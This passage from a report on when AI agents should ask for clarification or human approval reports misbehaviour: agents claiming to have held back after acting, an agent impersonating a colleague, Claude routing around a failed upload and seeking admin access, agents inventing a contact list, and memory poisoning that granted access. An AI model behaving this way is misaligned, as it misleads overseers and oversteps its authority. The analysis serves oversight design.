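Within each model, success on one version of a pair had a slight negative correlation with success on the other (−0.10 on average), so being good at the work did not make a model good at stopping. Many of the errors would have happened even with more searching, because in 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the evidence in a tool's output.

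Liu and colleagues also recorded how agents failed on tasks they should have left alone. In 19.7% of runs, the agent acted anyway and expressed no reservation. In 17.8%, it held back without explaining why. An accounts agent that failed this way would leave an invoice unpaid without telling anyone that it needed a decision. In another 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. This is the most dangerous failure, because if an accounts agent made a payment this way, a manager who read its summary would believe the money was still in the account. In one task, three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account had too little money.

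Language models generated the AgentAbstain tasks and judged the agents' replies, so some scores may reflect faulty tasks or faulty judging. Three people each checked 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

### Saying and doing

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats asking for a fact ("Which of the two reports do you mean?") and asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") as separate responses. HiL-Bench and AgentAbstain do not make this distinction.

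Ten models judged proposed actions in 156 short scenarios, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a fact or refuse. They then carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when doing the tasks than when judging proposals, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models did not see the proposed action during the tasks, so some of them may have chosen a milder one that needed no approval. Even so, a company that tests its agent by asking "would you pay this invoice without checking?" is likely to overestimate how often the agent will check.

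There was often no obvious right answer to compare the models with. Three people labelled the 156 scenarios independently, and all three agreed on only 79. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, they made the correct decision at least 97% of the time. The models were much more reliable at following a rule about when to ask than at working out what the rule should be.

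### Training agents to ask

Most training rewards a model for finishing the task or for producing answers that people like, and neither reward penalises a confident guess that happens to work. Trinh and colleagues rewarded the questions directly. They trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 others, then repeated the experiment with a second domain. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

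These numbers set a threshold for when asking is worthwhile. In a task with four gaps, a question that uncovers a new one adds 0.3 to the reward immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. If the chance of uncovering a new gap is x, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55x > 0.1(1 − x), or when x is above about 15%. A model trained on this reward should therefore ask even when it is fairly sure that the question will be wasted. A company whose managers are busy would want a larger penalty for wasted questions.

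Precision, recall and the pass rate all improved on the test tasks in both domains. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about code, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill. However, both domains used the same kinds of planted gap and the same simulated person, so the model may also have learned some habits that suit this test.

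Training can reduce the number of questions too. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to question the user before a separate coding agent starts work. They first measured which missing details most reduced the agent's success. Error messages ranked highest, though the margins of error overlapped. They then examined which questions users could answer. Someone who reports a fault can usually give the web address in the error message, but not the state of an internal component.

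CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were both useful and answerable. With CLARITI asking the questions, the coding agent solved 36.8% of 500 vague reports, matching its result with GPT-5. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Additional questions often didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, because they added irrelevant material to what the agent had to read. Both sets of questions went to a simulated user, so the test didn't measure whether people would lose patience with them.

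Commercial developers also train for this. Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming.

### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used the company's models as agents in late 2025 and early 2026, both in its coding agent, Claude Code, and through its API. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to the post's summary, which the investment professionals' society CFA UK reproduces.

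Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

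Other explanations are possible. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and some newcomers may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder work, which needs more correction. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a switch to automated checks by default for most subscription plans, so the February figures come from an earlier version of the product.

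The study also found that when Claude Code stopped itself, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to request credentials or access, and 11% to request approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of those interruptions may mark points where the agent should have asked.

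### Frequent questions and well-aimed questions

Anthropic's counts and the benchmark scores can both be accurate, because an agent can ask often and still ask about the wrong things. Suppose an agent handles 100 complicated invoices, each with one question that only the manager can answer. The agent asks 20 questions, six of which are among those 100, and the manager interrupts eight times. The agent asks 2.5 times as often as the manager interrupts, but its precision is 30%, its recall is 6%, and its Ask-F1 is 10%.

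How often users interrupt an agent is also a poor standard for how often it should ask. A manager who has turned on automatic approval may never see that the agent treated an email as proof of a price rise, so she has no reason to interrupt. Her low rate of interruption is therefore weak evidence of how many questions the agent failed to ask.

The coding results in HiL-Bench show the same mismatch. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, the most of the four models in the table, but had the lowest Ask-F1. GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5 questions per task and scored slightly higher because more than half of its questions targeted a real gap.

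Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of asking about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A simulated user with a detailed personal profile restated each task in their own words, sometimes leaving things out. On average, the agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the restated ones. They asked 609 questions in all, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted.

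Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question was not enough to recover the loss. Missing questions were only part of the problem. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had told the agent to stop before a certain step, and the scoring counted the stop as a failure.

Claude Opus 4.6 is likely to complete a larger share of routine requests than the 39.3% it scored on the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues. They kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and every gap in those tasks was serious enough to ruin the result. Many real tasks have no such gap, or have one that a sensible guess would fill.

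The field study has different limitations. Anthropic studied its own products, used its own model to classify the sessions, and has a commercial interest in showing that customers can trust its agents. The figures on questions, interruptions and automatic approval come only from Claude Code, which people use mostly for programming, where an agent's work is easier to test than in accounting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

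The accounts department could not learn from either kind of evidence how many necessary questions its own agent fails to ask. To find out, a clerk would have to review a sample of finished invoices, including those on which the agent asked nothing, and mark where it should have asked.

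## How uncertainty builds up over many steps

The threshold rule covers one decision at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If a task needs n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. A fifty-step task with 99% reliability per step succeeds about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step task with 95% reliability per step succeeds about 36% of the time. Few people watching a demonstration would notice if the reliability of each step rose from 99% to 99.9%, but that change would raise the success rate on fifty-step tasks from about 60% to 95%.

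### Related errors and repaired errors

The formula is only a baseline, because an agent's errors are often related and it repairs some of them. Suppose an agent misreads one task in a hundred and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no other errors. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 99% of its fifty-step tasks instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but immediately corrects four errors in five has an effective error rate of 1%, so it completes 82% of twenty-step tasks instead of the 36% it would complete without corrections.

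Agents can repair errors when they get a signal that a step has failed. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks in which agents typed commands into a computer. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model, the agent hit an error, diagnosed it and fixed it. A failed command usually produces an error message, which an agent doesn't get when it misreads an email.

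A model that sees its own mistakes in the record of its work can also become more likely to make new ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Telling the model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but the test task did not depend on earlier turns. In the invoice task, an agent limited to recent turns would lose the manager's original request. According to a summary of the self-conditioning research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the problem too, but letting a model reason at length before answering removed it.

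*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most models this drop was steeper than pⁿ predicts, which the researchers attribute to agents persisting in their mistakes. Success then levelled off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, so pⁿ does not fit this part of the curve well either.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure at each step rises or falls as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays roughly constant, then concluded in 2026 that it falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it accelerates, and advises companies to plan for lower success rates than a constant risk would predict. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why success rates on tasks of different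 lengths cannot settle the question. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After twenty steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so 87% of those still running are easy and the average risk is about 2.2%. The risk appears to have fallen, although it stayed the same within each task.

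Running each task twice gives better evidence. On Zhao's assumptions, if the risk within each task is constant, an agent should succeed in both runs as often as it succeeds in one run of a task twice as long. Zhao tested this on two data releases from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the older release, five leading models succeeded in both runs more often than they would under constant risk, which suggests that risk rises during a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take people. The pattern could also arise because the time a task takes people is a loose measure of its difficulty. An accounts department therefore can't rely on a general curve relating success to task length, and has to measure success on its own invoices.

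### How an early guess becomes a fact

Suppose the agent decides at its third step that "the new prices" in the email apply to this order. It then correctly adds 8% to £5,000, confirms that the result matches the invoice, checks the supplier's bank details and drafts the ledger entry. A clerk who inspected any of these later steps would find no mistake in it, because the error is in the earlier assumption that they all share.

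To find where such errors start, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch an early error and go on to succeed. People also did not check most of the model's judgements.

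In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the chat system as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking a question, but the agent never checked whether Alex had received it.

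An agent's notes can make a guess harder to correct. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the history with a summary, and many agents also save notes for later sessions. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that this process can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement. In one attack, a memory product turned a planted sentence saying that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into a statement that Alice had administrator clearance, and an agent then granted access because of it. Once the summary has replaced the original remark, the agent can no longer check the statement against it.

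A note can also discourage the agent from looking for contrary evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a service failure, becomes less likely to try the service again, and so does not discover that it now works. An accounts agent with the note "price rise agreed" would have little reason to search for a message withdrawing the rise.

### How a doubt disappears

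The agent may flag its doubt when it first reads the email and still lose it later. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested whether ten facts planted in a coding agent's history survived repeated summaries. The first summary kept none of them. In one version of the test, 106 of 108 summaries contained none, and the other two contained all ten only because the agent had happened to find them again during a search. The test covered one agent on one workload, but it shows that a warning can disappear at the first summary.

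An uncertainty signal can also mislead, because its number may stay the same while its meaning changes between the part of a system that produces it and the part that uses it. This can happen at each of the three points where Xia and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty propagation, find the most damage: when one component hands work to another, when the system turns a signal into a decision, and when it saves something for later.

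Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the email is genuine. If a later step uses this as 95% confidence that the payment is correct, the score has moved from one object to another, which Xia and colleagues call object drift. They use "role mismatch" for cases where a system uses a score for a more demanding purpose than the one it was designed for. For example, a search tool might score emails by relevance to rank them. If the payment step then requires a score above 0.9, it treats relevance as proof that a price is correct. Better calibration would fix neither problem, because both scores could be accurate about what they originally measured.

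Xia and colleagues recommend that a signal keep its scope, source, object and intended use when it moves. In the invoice case, the agent's note could read, "Price £5,400, from a buyer's email. Unconfirmed: whether the email covers this order and whether the buyer could accept a rise. Use for drafting only." *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces a set of memory-system instructions that tells the model to caveat uncertain information instead of storing it as an unqualified fact. A model may not always follow such an instruction. A form with a compulsory field for unconfirmed points is safer, provided that the payment software blocks payment while the field contains anything.

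### Permission for each step and permission for the sequence

Authority can go wrong over several steps even when the agent has every fact right. Armesto and Kolb state the condition formally. Let a₁ to a_k be a sequence of actions, and let D_j be the delegation envelope at step j, the set of actions that the organisation has approved in advance. The sequence is authorised only if

a₁ ∈ D₁, a₂ ∈ D₂, …, a_k ∈ D_k, and G(a₁, …, a_k) is true,

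where G is a separate test of the sequence as a whole. Permission for every step is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The result follows directly from how Armesto and Kolb define an authorised sequence, so it is no evidence of how often agents break such rules. Its practical value is in what they put into G: the order of steps, the separation of duties, cumulative risk, whether one step removes the means of undoing another, and whether an approval carries over to later steps.

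Under separation of duties, an old accounting control, a company may let an employee draft and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. An agent that did both for one payment would pass a check on each action and still break the rule. Similarly, when the agent amends the purchase order so that the invoice passes the 2% test, the fault lies in the combination of actions.

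Risk can accumulate even when every payment is within the limit. If a company lets an agent pay up to £250 without approval, the agent can spend £5,000 in twenty payments. A cap on the running total would prevent this, but the company has to decide which payments to count together. A monthly cap for each supplier would miss twenty payments to twenty suppliers, and a cap for each agent would miss payments split between two agents. Software outside the agent should keep the total, since the agent may leave it out of its own summaries.

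The threshold rule can also fail when the agent applies it to each of the twenty payments separately. With £250 at stake and a question costing £5, the agent may pay whenever it is more than 98% sure. But if all twenty payments rest on the same email, they will be right or wrong together. Misreading the email would then cost £5,000, while one £5 question would cover all twenty payments, so the agent should be more than 99.9% sure before it makes the first payment.

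### Substitution at obstacles

Some of the most consequential questions arise only when the agent's chosen method fails. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the action and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

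Either route would have delivered the report, but the public site would have let anyone read it. The choice of an internal drive had implicitly limited who could read the report. When Claude looked for another way to reach the goal, it treated the drive only as a means of delivery and dropped that limit. In another internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic selected these cases for a product announcement, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

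An obstacle may also be a control that is working properly. If the payment system rejects £5,400 because the agent's limit is £5,000, an agent that treats the rejection as a technical fault might send £5,000 and then £400. Before using another route, an agent should check whether the new route changes who will see the result, what authority is needed or whether anyone can reverse the result. If any of these would change, the agent needs fresh approval, because the original request did not cover the new route. But if the upload fails, the agent can reasonably use a second internal drive that has the same readers.

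### Chains of agents

An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent. Suppose the accounts agent guesses that the price rise is valid and tells a payment agent, "Pay this supplier £5,400." The payment agent receives an amount and an instruction, with no sign that either depends on a guess. It has less reason to question the payment than the accounts agent had, because it never saw the email.

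In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use an idea from management theory to explain how misunderstandings spread between agents. A subordinate who accepts someone's authority has a zone of indifference, a range of instructions that the subordinate carries out without examining them. Current AI systems have a similar zone because they comply with any request that does not trigger a safety rule. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass down the whole chain, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". The paper proposes building agents that challenge a permitted request, or ask a person to verify it, when it is ambiguous in context.

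Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were the exported list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

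Adding an agent to check the work may help less than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using models from different companies reduces the overlap, but the agents in AI Village already came from different companies. A checking agent also inherits the first agent's assumptions if it reads only that agent's summary.

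Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting authority through privilege attenuation. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions that the task needs, and a further rule can restrict which permissions it may pass on. The accounts agent might have access to every supplier's account, but it would let the payment agent make only one payment, to one supplier. This limits the damage from a compromised or mistaken agent further down the chain, but privilege attenuation does not correct the guess. If the accounts agent sets the permission at "up to £5,400", that permission already includes the disputed £400. The limit should stay at £5,000 until someone with authority approves more.

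An agent can also exceed its authority by working through another agent. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to pay invoices can ask one that is, and the second agent might treat the request as approved. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, because an instruction from another agent does not prove that a person approved it.

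Monitoring a chain is difficult for similar reasons. Agent A may be unable to observe C directly, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check C's work and send A a signed report, for example with a quality score of 0.87. The signature proves who wrote the report, but A also needs to know what the score measures and which assumptions C made, so the report should include the same details as the agent's own notes. Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but do not test it.

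### Where checkpoints belong

At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person or an independent program has reviewed its work. Checkpoints after every step would exhaust the reviewers, so a company has to place them where a review prevents the most harm.

One review should come just after the agent forms its plan. Faults tend to enter early, and in a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure in a team of three agents. A plan is also easier to correct before the agent acts on it, and people appear to examine plans more closely than single actions (Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission requests). The agent should look up the order and read the email before it presents the plan, since it cannot ask about a price difference it has not found. If an obstacle later makes the agent change the plan, the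 new plan needs a review too.

Before any irreversible step, the agent should also combine its doubts about everything the step depends on. Suppose it is 99% sure of each of four things: the email is genuine, it covers this order, it states the rise correctly, and nobody has withdrawn it. Each figure is above the 98.75% threshold for a £400 loss. If the four are independent, however, the chance that all of them hold is only 96%. The expected loss from paying is then about £16, which is more than the £5 cost of asking, so the agent should ask. Tomašev and colleagues also base the response to a failure on reversibility. The system may automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but must stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

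Cumulative limits also need checkpoints, because no single step triggers them. These limits can apply to money spent, messages sent, records changed or failed attempts. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Long tasks can also justify reviews at fixed intervals. Suppose a task has fifty steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every review finds every error, and the agent can safely repeat its work. With one review at the end, the agent repeats the whole task whenever it fails and takes about 83 steps on average. With a review every ten steps, it repeats only the ten steps since the last review, and the average falls to about 55 steps. The average number of reviews per task rises from fewer than two to between five and six.

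These figures depend on the reviewer seeing the original evidence. A manager who reads only "price rise agreed, 8%" at the checkpoint will probably approve the payment, but one who reads the email may notice that it names no order. Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers who read the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures in their sample, though they did not test this by rerunning the tasks.

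Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a system's state that it can return to after an error. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also does not reverse a payment. If the agent is restored to a point before it paid the £5,400, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. Because the model writes the request afresh, the wording may differ enough to escape a check for duplicates. The company therefore needs a payment record that survives the restoration, and the payment system has to check it before releasing money.

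## Decisions the law reserves for people

For some decisions about people, the law requires a person to take part, or lets the affected person request one, even when the agent is accurate enough to act alone under the threshold rule. Most of these laws do not cover the £5,400 invoice, because settling a £400 dispute between two companies is not a decision about an individual. They could apply if the agent then decided that the buyer who accepted the price rise should lose his job.

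### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. An agent that sorts a manager's email by urgency also makes choices about people, but the effects are normally too small for the article to apply.

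An organisation may still automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under the official text, which DATUREX reproduces, a decision under any of these exceptions may use "special categories" of data, such as health or religion, only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest.

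These rules apply regardless of error rates. A lender whose software makes half as many mistakes as its staff still needs one of the exceptions. The right to contest also lets people tell someone who can change the result about harm that the organisation may have left out of its own value for L.

### When a score is the decision

Lenders often base decisions on scores calculated by another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a lender refused a consumer credit because of such a score. The consumer then asked for an explanation of the logic behind the score and for data to be erased. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision by calculating the score.

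In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person, in the wording that Michalsons quotes. The court rejected a narrower reading, under which SCHUFA had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. It reasoned that this reading would leave a gap in the law, because the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which usually could not explain the score, and not on the agency, which could.

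The judgment does not define "strongly" with a percentage. In this case, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU left that court to decide whether an exemption in German law allowed the scoring anyway.

Suppose a letting company's agent scores each tenancy application, and a clerk rejects every applicant who scores below 0.4. The clerk signs the letters, but the agent has in effect chosen the tenants. This resembles the distinction between formal and real authority in the economics of delegation. SCHUFA passed its score to a separate company, so applying the SCHUFA ruling to an agent and a clerk in the same office is an inference. Within one organisation, the usual question is whether the clerk was really involved in the decision.

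The ruling also matters for chains of agents. If one agent estimates an applicant's income and a second automatically rejects anyone below a limit, the estimate may legally count as the decision, even though the second agent sends the refusal. A company that reviews only the last step would then miss that decision.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

Article 22 remains in force in the EU (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*), but the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the new articles permit automated decisions with safeguards, except where special category data is involved.

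A letting company in Lyon that wants its agent to reject rental applicants on its own must therefore fit the decision into one of the EU's three exceptions. In Leeds, the same company can generally go ahead if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides the required safeguards. The UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the company to tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

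Two restrictions remain. An organisation may not make a significant decision by automated means alone if it uses special category data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets strict conditions of necessity or legal authority, as well as substantial public interest. It also may not do so if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis which, according to Wiggin, covers purposes such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

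The restriction on special category data is harder to follow with an agent than with fixed-rule software. The designer of a scoring program that takes only income, rent and references knows it will not use medical information. But an agent that can search an inbox may open a letter in which an applicant attributes a gap in employment to illness. If the agent takes the letter into account, a decision that began lawfully may become unlawful. *ICO Tech Futures Report* (Gupte, 2026) lists such unintended processing among the regulator's concerns about agents. The company can reduce the risk more reliably by blocking the agent's access to such letters than by telling it to ignore them.

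The UK's safeguards also depend on the affected person to act. Most recipients in the Robodebt pilots never made contact, and if tenants respond at a similar rate, most wrongful rejections will stand, however good the appeal process is. A company can't treat a low number of complaints as proof that its agent decides well.

### What makes human involvement count

Both systems of law depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. The UK text defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

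Data protection regulators have developed the test in guidance. In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that reviewers should have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it rather than apply it routinely. Under European guidance on human intervention, which the ICO quoted the same year, the reviewer must have the power and ability to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Burges Salmon reports that the ICO's 2026 draft also covers when the reviewer becomes involved and how the organisation has trained them.

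Each condition can fail when an agent screens job applicants. Suppose the agent rejects 400 applicants a day and one recruiter has to confirm the rejections. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which is too little to read a CV and compare it with the job description. If she sees only the agent's summary and score, more time will not help, because the summary may leave out the qualification that the agent overlooked. If she has never done the job that the applicants want, she may read the full CV and still miss the mistake. And if she needs her manager's approval whenever she overrules the agent, she may find an error and let it pass. Data Protection Report (2019) notes that reviewers also need to be confident that the organisation will not penalise them for overriding the system.

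Many organisations appear to fail the test without realising it. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, many of the employers had described their tools as support for human decisions. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the economy, but they show that an employer's description of its tools is poor evidence of whether a person makes the decision.

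Under the 2019 guidance, organisations should monitor whether reviewers routinely agree with the system, because a decision may count as solely automated if the organisation cannot show that a person assessed it. The agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the recruiter overrules the agent on 20 of 1,000 rejections. If 20 of the rejections were mistakes, she may have caught them all. If 100 were mistakes, she caught at most 20, so at least 80 wrong rejections stood. In both cases, she agreed with the agent 98% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, the employer needs someone to judge a sample of applications without seeing the agent's answer.

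### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those for hiring and dismissing staff, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits.

Under Article 14, the supplier must enable the person overseeing the system to understand what it can and cannot do, detect malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

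Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the supplier must make human intervention possible, in proportion to the risk. A company could therefore meet Article 14 by having someone watch many decisions and stop the system when something looks wrong. Article 22 would still restrict the individual decisions that nobody reviewed.

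The ability to stop a system is less useful when the system works quickly. An agent that reads an employee's file, drafts a dismissal letter and sends it within a minute may finish before the overseer has opened the first document. To make intervention possible in practice, the supplier would have to build in a pause before the agent sends the letter.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until then, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide limit on solely automated decisions about people.

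California took a narrower approach in September 2026, when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. In the case of the buyer who accepted the price rise, an agent could collect the emails and compare them with the company's purchasing rules, but a person would have to decide whether to dismiss him. The ban raises the same practical difficulty as Article 22, because an employer can have a manager sign a dismissal without considering it. It also does not cover choices that can lead to firing, such as which employees the agent investigates.

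### The UK regulator's expectations for agents

These laws apply to agents without mentioning them, so regulators have begun to explain how. The ICO wrote in a January 2026 report on agents that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted in Gupte). On 8 October it asked organisations for evidence about six problems, including security, automated decisions and how to explain what an agent does with personal data.

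Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO already expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions. This would help when a decision goes wrong and the affected person asks for human intervention, because the organisation needs to identify someone who can provide it.

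An agent's work is hard to explain in advance because its sources can change each time it runs. The ICO questions whether one general notice before the work starts is enough, and accepts that further notices and approval steps may slow users down. It does not say how many steps would be enough.

Much of this remains unfinished. The ICO published its main guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft in March. Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) says the regulator will publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow a separate process, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says it will probably not take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more force than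 ordinary guidance.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published more detailed guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It launched the first version in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), creates no legal duties of its own.

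IMDA first asks an organisation to decide whether a task suits an agent, since a fixed workflow may serve some tasks better. The organisation should consider how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is, given the agent's autonomy and exposure to untrusted data. It then has to choose which tools and data the agent can use, which steps the agent must follow, and how staff will take it offline if it malfunctions. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. People should generally not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves, so a buyer who cannot approve a £400 increase could not authorise an agent to approve it.

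IMDA recommends four kinds of checkpoint for human approval. The last column applies them to the accounts agent.

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | Possible use in accounts |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in health or law, actions that may create liability | Telling the supplier that the company owes £5,400 |
| Irreversible actions | Deleting data permanently, sending communications, making payments | Paying the £5,400 |
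| Unusual behaviour | Using a system outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Searching staff records for evidence about a price |
| Limits that users set | Purchases above an amount that the user chooses | Any price increase above £100, if the manager asks to see them |

If a company applied the second row to every payment, a person would have to approve even the £5,090 invoice that was paid automatically under the old 2% rule. IMDA does not call for this. It acknowledges that continuously overseeing everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale, and describes one arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above an amount the organisation has to choose.

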